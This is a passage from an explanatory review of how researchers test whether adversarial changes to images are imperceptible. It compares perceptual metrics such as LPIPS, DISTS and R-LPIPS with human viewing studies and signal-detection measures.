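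Ding and colleagues tested DISTS on 105 computer-generated versions of 21 textures, and on a second set in which people ranked altered copies of ten textures by similarity to the original. Its scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with the human judgements, depending on the set and the correlation coefficient used. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021), which proposes a successor, describes DISTS as sensitive to damaged structure and robust to substituted texture. This tolerance makes DISTS better suited to testing whether an image keeps its content or looks natural than whether a change is strictly imperceptible, because someone who sees both images may notice a changed texture, such as grass.

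### Fezza and colleagues' database of adversarial images

To grade a metric on images that people have scored, researchers usually report a correlation. The Spearman rank correlation compares two orderings. If $r_i$ is the difference between an image's place in the human ordering and its place in the metric's ordering, then for $n$ images without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

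Spearman's rank correlation compares how a metric and human viewers order the same images. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five gives 0.9. Researchers often also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, usually after fitting a curve to the metric's values. Neither coefficient gives the metric score at which a change becomes visible.

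In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues built what they believed was the first database of adversarial images with human scores for how visible the changes were. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and ran six attacks against one classifier at five strengths each, producing 360 images. They chose strengths ranging from invisible changes to severe damage. For the simplest attack, the largest setting was 200 times the smallest.

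Eighteen people rated every image in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Participants knew that the original was always on the left of the screen and the adversarial image on the right. They rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The average ratings covered the whole scale fairly evenly, apart from a cluster near 5 that came mostly from DeepFool, an attack that usually makes very small changes.

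The team then compared these averages with fifteen perceptual or quality metrics and the three pixel distances.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.275 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.357 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.533 |
| VSI | 0.876 | 0.955 | 0.634 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.416 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.613 |
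| UQI | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.571 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

*The ten metrics left out of the table had rank correlations from 0.914 to 0.954.*

MAD (Most Apparent Distortion), which combines one calculation for barely visible damage with another for obvious damage, came first on every measure. VSI gives more weight to eye-catching regions, and UQI is a forerunner of SSIM. L∞, the distance behind the common 8/255 limit, came last by a wide margin. One likely reason is that L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel value, so it can be the same whether every pixel changed or only a few did.

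Fezza and colleagues concluded that pixel distances are unsuitable and that perceptual metrics are a solid alternative. Their results support this for L∞ but give little support for it for L2. In rank correlation with human judgements, L2 tied with PSNR and beat thirteen of the fifteen metrics, including SSIM. L2 and PSNR necessarily tied because PSNR is calculated from L2 and all the images were the same size. PSNR's higher Pearson correlation therefore reflects only how well the fitted curve suited its scale. L2 still had a higher Pearson correlation than seven of the fifteen metrics. The study did not include LPIPS, DISTS or CIEDE2000.

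### Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's same-or-different test

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted a distance metric that would work across many kinds of attack, so that they could train a single classifier to resist all of them. Before relying on LPIPS, they tested it with participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one picture for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for one second, then said whether the two pictures were the same or different.

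The test covered seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, limit LPIPS instead of pixel distance. Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs "different".

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
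| Slight warping (StAdv) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

*Share of altered pairs that participants called different.*

At the common limit of 8/255, participants reported a difference in 39% of pairs, far above the rate for identical pictures. However, each attack targeted a classifier hardened against it. Attacks on hardened classifiers seem to affect people more, so the figure might be lower for attacks on an undefended classifier.

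Laidlaw and colleagues next compared the average distance for each attack with the share of "different" answers. LPIPS on AlexNet gave a correlation of 0.94, better than L2, SSIM, or LPIPS on the other networks they tried. LPIPS beat L2 even on an untrained network with random weights. They used a version of LPIPS without the weights learned from human choices and took the square root of the summed differences, so their values are not on the same scale as those from the standard formula.

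We can infer little about single images from a correlation of 0.94 between averages, because seven attacks at three strengths provide at most 21 averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between pictures. The last two rows of the table also show that attacks with the same LPIPS limit differed in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, participants reported a difference in 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs. PPGD may have stopped further below the limit, which could explain part of the gap, but the limit alone is not enough to predict the rate.

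### Why the studies reach different conclusions

L2 did well in the first study and poorly in the second mainly because the attacks differed. Fezza and colleagues used six attacks that all add something like noise to the pixels, and their test images were twelve photographs repeated with different amounts of it. More noise usually looks worse, so any reasonable measure of the total amount will rank these images well. Laidlaw and colleagues included warping and recolouring, which can produce large pixel distances with little visible effect. L2 and L∞ distances differed enormously between types of attack in their study, while LPIPS gave similar values to attacks that people found similarly visible. Setting one limit for every attack requires a metric that can make such comparisons across attack types.

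A metric's correlation with human judgement also depends on the range of damage in the dataset. Almost any metric correlates highly when many of the comparisons are between ruined photographs and untouched ones, because it is easy to agree on which looks worse. Most attack papers need a metric for much smaller differences, near the threshold of visibility. The viewing tasks also differ. A viewer with both pictures on the screen can search for a change, while Laidlaw and colleagues' participants had to remember the first picture.

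*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting human ratings of unrestricted attacks, sets metrics a harder test and reaches a bleaker result. It compares 15 full-reference metrics with the average human rating of each image, separately for each of six attacks. This removes the easy contrasts between attacks, which helped LPIPS in Laidlaw and colleagues' study. No metric reliably followed people's ratings on all six. For an attack called SemAdv, nearly all the metrics had moderate positive correlations with the ratings. For two others, cAdv and AdvPP, the correlations were close to zero, and some were negative. TOPIQ, a recent metric based on a trained network, was the most consistent, especially on attacks that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The order of the metrics changed so much between attacks that a good result on one was little guide to the next. (Liu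 and colleagues' comparison of 24 metrics comes up in the next section, with the viewing tests.)

The three results are compatible because a metric can correlate very well with the amount of noise and fairly well with the average visibility of different attacks, yet still fail to rank two images from the same attack by visibility.

### When an attack optimises against the metric

These correlations come from images made entirely or mostly without the metric. If an attack program tries to fool a classifier while keeping a metric's value low, it will tend to find images for which the metric underestimates the visible change. A low value is then evidence only that the program stayed within its limit. In Sharif and colleagues' L∞ study, people's accuracy fell even though the attack was steered towards a high SSIM, which suggests that the problem is real.

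Ghildyal and Liu tested how easily small changes can alter a metric's output. They used the BAPPS cases in which all five people had chosen the same version, shrank the patches to 64 by 64 pixels, and altered the preferred version until the metric gave it the larger distance. If nobody can see the alteration, people should still prefer that version, so the metric's new ordering is wrong.

| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Orderings flipped by small changes to many pixels | Orderings flipped by changing one pixel |
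|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

*The last two columns cover only cases where the metric first agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR is another network-based metric.*

The changes in the third column were at most about 4/255 per value, half the common limit. LPIPS on AlexNet agreed best with people but was among the easiest metrics to flip. DISTS also agreed well with people and resisted small changes well, but altering a single pixel flipped it in two cases out of three.

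Ghildyal and Liu ran no viewing test to confirm that the changes were invisible. They relied on the small average pixel error, their own inspection and, for warping attacks, a user study from earlier work. This evidence is probably enough for the faintest changes but is less convincing for the one-pixel attack. In their example, the error of 1.38 implies that one pixel changed by roughly 88 levels out of 255 in each colour channel, and an attentive viewer might see that dot in a small patch.

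The flip rate also depends on how close the two versions were before the attack. On pairs of compressed photographs from an image-compression contest, the attack flipped L2 in over 99% of cases at 256 by 256 pixels. On another dataset at the same resolution, where at least 85% of people had preferred one version, it flipped L2 in only 6% of cases and LPIPS in 73%. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing metrics on the same dataset than for describing a metric in general.

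Most of these attacks increase the distance a metric assigns to a similar picture. Someone who wants to pass off a visible change as small needs to lower the distance instead. Ghildyal and Liu tried this too, altering the version that people had found less similar so that LPIPS would give it the smaller distance. They succeeded in 60% of the cases where LPIPS had originally matched human judgement.

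Reporting a second metric that was not used in the attack gives some protection. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered images using only LPIPS on AlexNet, then scored them with other metrics. Warping flipped SSIM in 4% of cases and DISTS in 6%, but it flipped one version of PIM, a metric trained on video without human ratings, in 31%. After they added more pixel changes, the rates rose to 26% for SSIM, 33% for DISTS and 43% for LPIPS on VGG. Metrics built on similar networks seem to share some weaknesses, so good scores on two of them are weaker evidence than two independent results.

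Laidlaw and colleagues' study offers some evidence that LPIPS can still predict visibility when attacks optimise against it. Two of their seven attacks optimised directly against an LPIPS limit, and the overall correlation was still 0.94. At the smallest limit, participants reported a difference in only 7% and 14% of the image pairs from these two attacks. Such optimisation weakens the link between LPIPS and visibility but does not necessarily destroy it, and a test with viewers can show how much of it remains.

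### R-LPIPS and later hardened metrics

One response is to train the metric on attacked images. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) kept the AlexNet features of LPIPS and retrained only the channel weights. Each training step searched for the small change to one of the two distorted pictures that would most disturb the predicted votes, then adjusted the weights to predict the human choice despite that change.

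R-LPIPS scored higher than LPIPS under attack on some types of distortion but not all. On distortions made by neural networks, an attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255 lowered the forced-choice score of LPIPS from 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. On traditional distortions such as blur and noise, R-LPIPS scored 66.3% under attack against 64.2% for LPIPS, but it scored 3.6 points lower than LPIPS on unattacked images. On colourised pictures, it scored slightly lower than LPIPS under the same attack (58.0% against 58.7%).

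Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for small changes that produce a large LPIPS distance. They pushed nearly every photograph in their test set above an LPIPS of 0.5, which they treat as the point where people can see a difference, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. R-LPIPS stayed far below 0.5, even when the search targeted it directly. They take this as proof that LPIPS is wrong and R-LPIPS right, but that follows only if the changes were nearly invisible. A limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, and Laidlaw and colleagues' participants reported a difference in 39% of pairs at the smaller limit of 8/255. Some of the large LPIPS values may therefore have been justified. The 0.5 threshold is also doubtful, because participants called only 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs different at an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

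Ghazanfari and colleagues' claim that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks is also uncertain. A classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had hardened using LPIPS classified 26.6% of images correctly under PPGD with an LPIPS limit of 0.5. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced this with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5, accuracy fell to 4.3%. Since R-LPIPS gives smaller values to the same perturbations, the second limit probably allows larger changes. Without a viewing test, it is hard to tell whether the R-LPIPS attack is stronger at the same visibility or just more visible.

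LipSim, a later metric, has a mathematical guarantee against small L2 changes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead hardens the whole image network of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and reports that the resulting metrics outperform both R-LPIPS and LipSim. After further training on forced-choice data, one version came close to DreamSim, a leading metric without such protection, while also resisting attack.

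To support a claim of imperceptibility, a metric must resist attack and also register the changes people see. A metric that barely reacts to any small change would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Forced-choice scores partly guard against this, because an unresponsive metric would not predict people's choices, but the test images mostly contain ordinary distortions. *SCOOTER*'s ratings of individual images would allow a more demanding test of whether a metric hardened against attack also matches human judgement on recoloured and regenerated images.

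## Testing whether people notice the change

Researchers use two main kinds of test to check whether a change is imperceptible to viewers. In a threshold test, they increase the change until the viewer notices it and record its size at that point. In a yes-or-no test, viewers judge finished images as "same" or "different", or as "normal" or "suspicious". Researchers then calculate the hit rate, which is the share of altered images that viewers flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images they flag. Researchers can use a threshold test to check whether a distance limit makes sense and a yes-or-no test to check the images that a particular attack produces.

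### How large a change has to be before people see it

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change an average viewer can detect. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the JND to test distance formulas without having to choose a limit in advance. They had surveyed 27 well-cited papers that used pixel distances. A fifth of the papers assumed a good match with human perception without giving evidence, and half used these distances because other papers did.

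Their test starts from a photograph $x_0$ and a pattern of change $v$. The pattern gets stronger by a factor $a$ until people notice it, at strength $a_v$. If a distance $D$ matches human perception, the pictures at the threshold should all lie equally far from the original, whatever the pattern, because they are equally hard to tell from it. Sen and colleagues therefore calculated the ratio

$$\kappa(D) = \frac{\max_v D(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}{\min_v D(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}.$$

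One limit could fit every pattern in the test if the ratio is 1, but a ratio of 10 means that people noticed one pattern at a tenth of the distance they needed to notice another.

The photographs were a panda, a macaw and a cat that often appear in attack papers, at 299 by 299 pixels. Two of the ten patterns came from standard attacks on the Inception V3 classifier: FGSM, the one-step method from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, and PGD, which takes many small steps. The other eight raised dark values and lowered bright ones in chosen places. The smallest changed a single red value, and the largest changed all 268,203 values. The rest changed scattered dots, the animal's eyes, or boxes in the centre of the picture.

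Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. They could step back to see the original. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people with strong records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each $5 for a session of about 33 minutes. In four of the 34 trials, the picture stayed clean until step 20 and then became very noisy, to check whether participants were paying attention. The analysis includes only the 42 people who responded between steps 18 and 22 on all four of these trials.

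| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network embedding (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

*Ratio of the largest to the smallest distance at which people noticed a change, from median thresholds. The macaw's L1 figure is probably a misprint for 49,559, which is what the published L2 results imply.*

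L3 is the general pixel-distance formula with $p = 3$. Earth mover's distance measures how much, and how far, the values in one picture's pixel histogram must be shifted to match the other's. The network embedding is a list of 2,048 numbers from the last hidden layer of Inception V3. None of these distances gave a ratio near 1. When Sen and colleagues repeated the calculation with the lower quartile of the thresholds instead of the median, the smallest ratio was still 5.7, for L3 on the macaw.

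The ratios are good evidence that no single limit fits all ten patterns, but they are a poor way to rank the formulas. MSE gives the same information as L2, but it squares the distance, so the macaw's ratio of 95.7 would become about 9,158. L∞ came last in Fezza and colleagues' study but looks relatively good in this table, probably in part because it can only range from 1 to 128 for the eight simple patterns.

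The L1 and L2 ratios also depend heavily on the patterns that change a single value. On about half of those trials, people saw no difference even at the maximum strength of 128 and gave up. The medians in the table exclude these trials. Counting them as thresholds just above 128 would lower the macaw's L2 ratio to roughly 34, which is still far too large for one limit to work.

In the cat photograph, a small box in the centre became noticeable only when its values had moved by 35 levels out of 255, but Inception V3 labelled the picture "lynx" from 20 levels on. Between those levels, a human inspector would miss the attack, and a defence that considers only L∞ changes up to 8 would not cover it. On the panda, people noticed the FGSM noise at 4 levels, so a limit of 8 admits changes that they can see.

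In the macaw results, people noticed grain at a smaller L2 distance than a smoother change. They noticed the PGD noise at a distance of 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, a typical change of about 2 levels per value. When every value moved towards mid-grey, which looks more like a loss of contrast, they noticed only at 4,402, or about 8.5 levels per value.

Sen and colleagues acknowledge that three photographs are a small sample. Their participants also watched the change grow, which an inspector normally would not. And this kind of threshold depends on how cautious the participant is, since one person may submit at the first suspicion while another waits to be certain.

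### Same-or-different tests need unaltered pairs

A yes-or-no test can account for viewers' caution about reporting a change by including unaltered images. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* reports a small example. Thirty-five people each saw 240 pairs of photographs for five seconds a pair and clicked "Identical" or "Different". A third of the pairs showed the same photograph twice, a third showed an original and a version altered by a standard attack, and a third showed an original and a version altered by the paper's own attack, which puts its changes in the busy parts of the picture. The left-right order was random.

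People clicked "Identical" much more often for the busy-region attack than for the standard one, and almost always for the pairs that really were identical. The paper concludes that viewers do not perceive its images as different from the originals. Its own statistics contradict this. One of its tests rejected the possibility that people chose "Identical" as often for these pairs as for truly identical ones, so they did notice some of the changes. The paper also compares the rates with 50%, which it treats as a random answer. But a viewer who sees no change does not toss a coin. Here, such a viewer would nearly always click "Identical", so the rate for identical pairs is the right comparison. (Showing that two rates are practically equal takes an equivalence test, which the next section explains.)

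### Liu and colleagues' three viewing conditions

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, with 20 attacks in 23 settings, six image collections and 1,526 completed questionnaires. Ten of the attacks alter an image to fool a trained classifier, usually with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The other ten are backdoor attacks, which tamper with the classifier, often through its training images, so that it gives a chosen label whenever a certain mark or effect appears. A backdoor image doesn't have to fool an untampered classifier, but people can still inspect it for signs of alteration.

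Liu and colleagues used pictures from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a collection of German traffic signs, and three sets of digits: house numbers, computer-generated digits, and handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 200 by 200 pixels and enlarged the others, most of which are tiny, to four times their size.

There were three versions of the 20-item questionnaire. In the first, people saw pairs of images and answered whether the two looked identical. A tenth of the pairs were true duplicates, and the rest showed an altered image beside its original. In the second, people saw three clean images from the same collection as examples, then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The third omitted the examples. Liu and colleagues chose senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions because they resemble the people who would check a dataset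 or a system. Some of the students already knew about adversarial images. Viewers who had no reason to suspect anything might flag fewer images.

| | Beside the original | With other clean images | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 504 | 512 | 510 |
| Judgements | 9,991 | 10,209 | 10,169 |
| Average hit rate | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

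Participants reached these hit rates quickly, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or less than five seconds a pair. When they saw the altered image beside the original, they flagged 17 of the attacks in more than 70% of cases. Noise attacks on already trained classifiers had an average hit rate of 62.0%, higher than the 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at the same limit of 8/255. The two figures are compatible because Liu and colleagues' participants could look back and forth between the pictures, which were often enlarged copies of tiny images.

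When attacked images were shown beside the originals, CW, which searches for the smallest L2 change that works, had the lowest hit rate, at 23.3%. WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps the picture, followed at 28.5%. Both rates are well above the 5.23% for identical pairs, so even these two attacks were not strictly imperceptible on average. Coloured patches were the most visible. A square patch had a hit rate of about 99% in all three conditions, as expected, since a patch has to stand out for the classifier to learn it.

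### The Instagram filter

One of the backdoor attacks applies Nashville, an Instagram filter that shifts the colours of the whole picture. People flagged 98.6% of these images when they saw them beside the originals, but only 33% to 39% in the other two conditions. ColorFool's blue wall is likewise obvious only beside the original.

Even 39% overstates how suspicious the filter looked, because people with no reference also flagged 23.70% of clean images. The filter therefore raised the flagging rate by at most about 15 percentage points. The difference was smaller for WaNet. People given clean examples flagged 17.8% of WaNet images and 12.46% of clean ones, while people without them flagged 32.6% and 23.70%.

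Other changes to the whole picture followed the same pattern. Their average hit rate fell from 72.9% beside the original to around 50% in the other two conditions. The average for patches fell only slightly, from 92.7% beside the original to 89.0% with other clean images.

### Separating good eyes from a quick trigger

Hit rates alone can mislead, because a viewer who flags everything catches every altered image. Psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), to separate the ability to tell two kinds of image apart from the willingness to flag:

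$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z$ is the same bell-curve conversion as $\Phi^{-1}$ in the smoothing formula, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Someone who flags altered and clean images at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is high or low.

Applied to Liu and colleagues' averages, the formula gives the following results for the two conditions in which people judged single images:

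$$\text{with other clean images: } 0.31 - (-1.15) = 1.46$$

$$\text{with no reference: } 0.46 - (-0.72) = 1.18$$

People without a reference flagged more images of both kinds, but they were worse at telling them apart. They had a false-alarm rate of 23.70% and a hit rate of 67.9%. If they had discriminated as well as people who saw clean examples, their hit rate would have been about 77% at the same false-alarm rate. On the usual assumptions behind d′, a person shown one altered and one clean image would pick out the altered one about 85% of the time with clean examples for reference and 80% of the time without them.

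Liu and colleagues interpreted the same results differently. They had expected people with no reference to do worst and were surprised that the hit rate rose, though they noted that these viewers became more aggressive and raised more false alarms. They still concluded that their results contradict the claim that adversarial images tend to escape novices who do not know the dataset. That conclusion holds if only missed adversarial images matter, but not if the measure is how well viewers distinguish adversarial images from others, which got worse.

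The d′ values come from arithmetic on published averages, not from Liu and colleagues' own analysis. Those averages pool many people, attacks and image collections, and a d′ calculated from pooled rates can differ from the average of individual d′ values. The d′ values also come without a margin of error, and they exclude the side-by-side condition because same-or-different judgements need a different formula. False alarm rates varied widely between collections. For handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, the rate rose from 30.3% with clean examples to 48.8% without, while for ImageNet photographs it stayed below 5.5% in every condition. The clean examples may have helped mostly by teaching people what a strange but unaltered digit looks like.

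### Picture size, content and careless participants

Liu and colleagues' numerical metrics gave almost the same pattern of results on all six image collections, but viewers' judgments varied between collections. When viewers had clean examples for reference, they missed small patches more often in ImageNet photographs than in the smaller images. They were also less likely to flag noise in these photographs, which have more detail to hide it. Computer-generated digits on plain backgrounds looked suspicious under most attacks, which fits Wang and Bovik's example of noise on a smooth face.

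The comparison cannot separate the effect of image size from that of content, because the ImageNet pictures are both larger and busier than the others. Enlarging the tiny images may also matter, because it turns each altered pixel into a visible block. A reader of an attack paper can infer little about traffic signs or digits from a viewing test on ImageNet photographs.

Liu and colleagues first tried to run the side-by-side test on Mechanical Turk. They collected 200 questionnaires at $0.50 each from workers with approval rates above 95%. Every questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different images. The workers answered "different" close to half the time for both kinds of pair, which means many of them, or bots answering in their place, were clicking at random. Liu and colleagues abandoned the trial because of the cost and the poor quality of the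 data.

Without the control pairs, the data could have passed for evidence of a fairly stealthy attack. Random clicking pulls every rate towards 50%, which would have made Liu and colleagues' most visible attacks look much harder to spot than they are. Mechanical Turk data are not always this bad, but interpreting the results requires a check. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants rarely called identical pairs different, and Sen and colleagues got usable data by paying more and discarding 26 of 68 participants.

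### How well metrics predicted the hit rates

Liu and colleagues used rank correlations to compare the average hit rates with 24 metrics. PSNR and SSIM rise with similarity, so their correlations are negative, but the table omits the minus signs.

| Metric | Beside the original | With other clean images | With no reference | Noise attacks only, with other clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
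| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

*SAM, the spectral angle mapper, comes from satellite imaging and compares the mix of colours in two images.*

When viewers saw the altered image beside the original, eleven of the 24 metrics had a correlation above 0.7 with their judgments, and L2 did as well as LPIPS. No metric reached 0.7 in the other two conditions. Some of this decline is expected, because a full-reference metric measures the distance from an original that these viewers never saw. The Instagram filter had the largest L2 distance of any attack, and people who saw both pictures agreed that the change was obvious, but those who saw only the filtered picture had no original to compare it with. LPIPS did better than L2 without the original, perhaps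 because it reacts less to changes that preserve edges and textures.

The last column shows that metrics can still track viewers' judgments when viewers don't have the original image. When Liu and colleagues considered only noise attacks, the correlation for LPIPS reached 0.81 with other clean images for reference and 0.75 with no reference at all. More noise makes a picture look both more different from its original and more suspicious on its own, so a metric that tracks the amount of noise will predict both. A filter makes a picture very different but not very suspicious, while a small patch makes it suspicious but not very different. Much of the disagreement between metrics and viewers therefore appears when different kinds of change are ranked together. Mixing them does not explain all of the disagreement, since the correlations were also weak within the patches and within the whole-picture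 changes, though each of those groups contains only a handful of attacks.

L∞ is the exception among noise attacks, with a correlation of 0.05. Many of these attacks used the same limit of 8/255, so L∞ barely differed between them. Where it did differ, a larger value did not always mean a more noticeable change. CW's largest single change was slightly bigger on average than FGSM's, although CW was the hardest attack to spot beside the original.

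Liu and colleagues call tests with people the gold standard, but suggest that metrics could replace them when an attack only adds noise within a tight limit. They consider 8/255 too large to go unnoticed. But their correlations use average rates for whole attacks, so the weak results for single images in *SCOOTER* still apply.

### Whether a faint change can sway people's choices

A change that nobody notices might still influence what people think they see. Testing this requires a different task, one that measures whether people's answers lean towards the attack's target label.

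Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made any influence on people easier to find by showing them each image only briefly. The 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The attack targeted ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The largest change to a pixel value was 32/255.

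Any heavy noise could make people less accurate, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed each photograph with its perturbation turned upside down. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. Participants made more mistakes with the aligned version. The difference was clear for cats versus dogs and broccoli versus cabbage, and borderline for spiders versus snakes ($p = 0.05$).

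In a further test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered by 40/255 towards "dog". They chose the targeted animal or vegetable more often than chance in all three pairs of labels. This is harder to explain by a loss of picture quality, which would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants. They report that errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down version, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.66. Cohen's *d*, which is different from d′, is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data. Researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. In a version with unlimited time, 50 people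 confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% with the flipped noise. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that some of that gap may come from noise covering an important part of the animal.

Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made their changes large enough to notice. Their results show that a visible change can push a hurried viewer towards a particular wrong answer, but they don't show that an invisible one can.

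Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the label a network gives to a strange image. They used computer-generated patterns, television static, digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects, and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to the network's answer. In two experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and 88% of participants in one and 90% in the other did better than chance.

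Those percentages are shares of participants, not of correct guesses. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) explains that a participant who matched the network on two images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network chose the same label.

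| Images | Labels to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated patterns | 2 | 74% and 62% | 50% |
| Computer-generated patterns | 48 | 10% and 10% | 2% |
| Television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects | 2 | 60% | 50% |

*Two figures in a row come from two separate experiments.*

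People beat chance, but none of the 335 participants in the 48-label experiments agreed with the network on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes. For example, the network labelled a bright orange curve a "volcano". When participants chose between the network's label and three random labels for images like this, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time (chance was 25%; Cohen's *d* 1.54). When the other three labels also fitted what was visible, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5% (*d* 0.30).

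The choice of image mattered just as much. For the same ten categories, people agreed with the network well above chance on the most recognisable images and below chance on the least recognisable ones, although the network was equally confident about both. When Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

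Both papers deal mainly with images that look plainly odd, many of which have no original. They provide evidence on whether people and networks use similar features, but neither tests whether a faint change to an ordinary photograph influences people.

Veerabadran and colleagues come closest to that question. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for instance. Since both copies showed the same scene, its visible content gave no reason to prefer one of them. The largest change to a pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used different comparisons:

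- One copy made networks more confident in the correct label and the other made them less confident. Sharpening or blurring might explain a preference here.
- One copy pushed networks towards a wrong label and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. The flip keeps the amount of noise equal, but the unflipped copies still looked more distorted.
- The copies pushed networks towards two different wrong labels, and people had to pick the one that looked more like the first label in some blocks of trials and more like the second in others. This rules out a simple preference for the cleaner copy, at the price of questions as odd as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

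People chose the network-favoured copy more often than chance in all three experiments, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the change. At 2/255 it was still statistically reliable but very small, with Cohen's *d* of 0.18 to 0.20. In the experiment with two wrong labels, people chose in line with the perturbation 52% of the time at that size, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images.

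We can be less certain that the changes went unnoticed. At 2/255, Laidlaw and colleagues' participants reported a difference only slightly more often than they did for identical pairs. But Sen and colleagues' participants noticed PGD noise on the macaw when the typical change was about that size, and Veerabadran and colleagues let people compare two versions for as long as they liked. The results establish that changes near the edge of visibility have a weak influence on people, but the people who were influenced may have noticed them.

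Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could use such changes to make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy, but they did not test this. The changes they tested affected people's responses only when the picture itself did not determine the answer. Participants made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered photograph, even at 16/255.

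## Judging whether an image looks natural without its original

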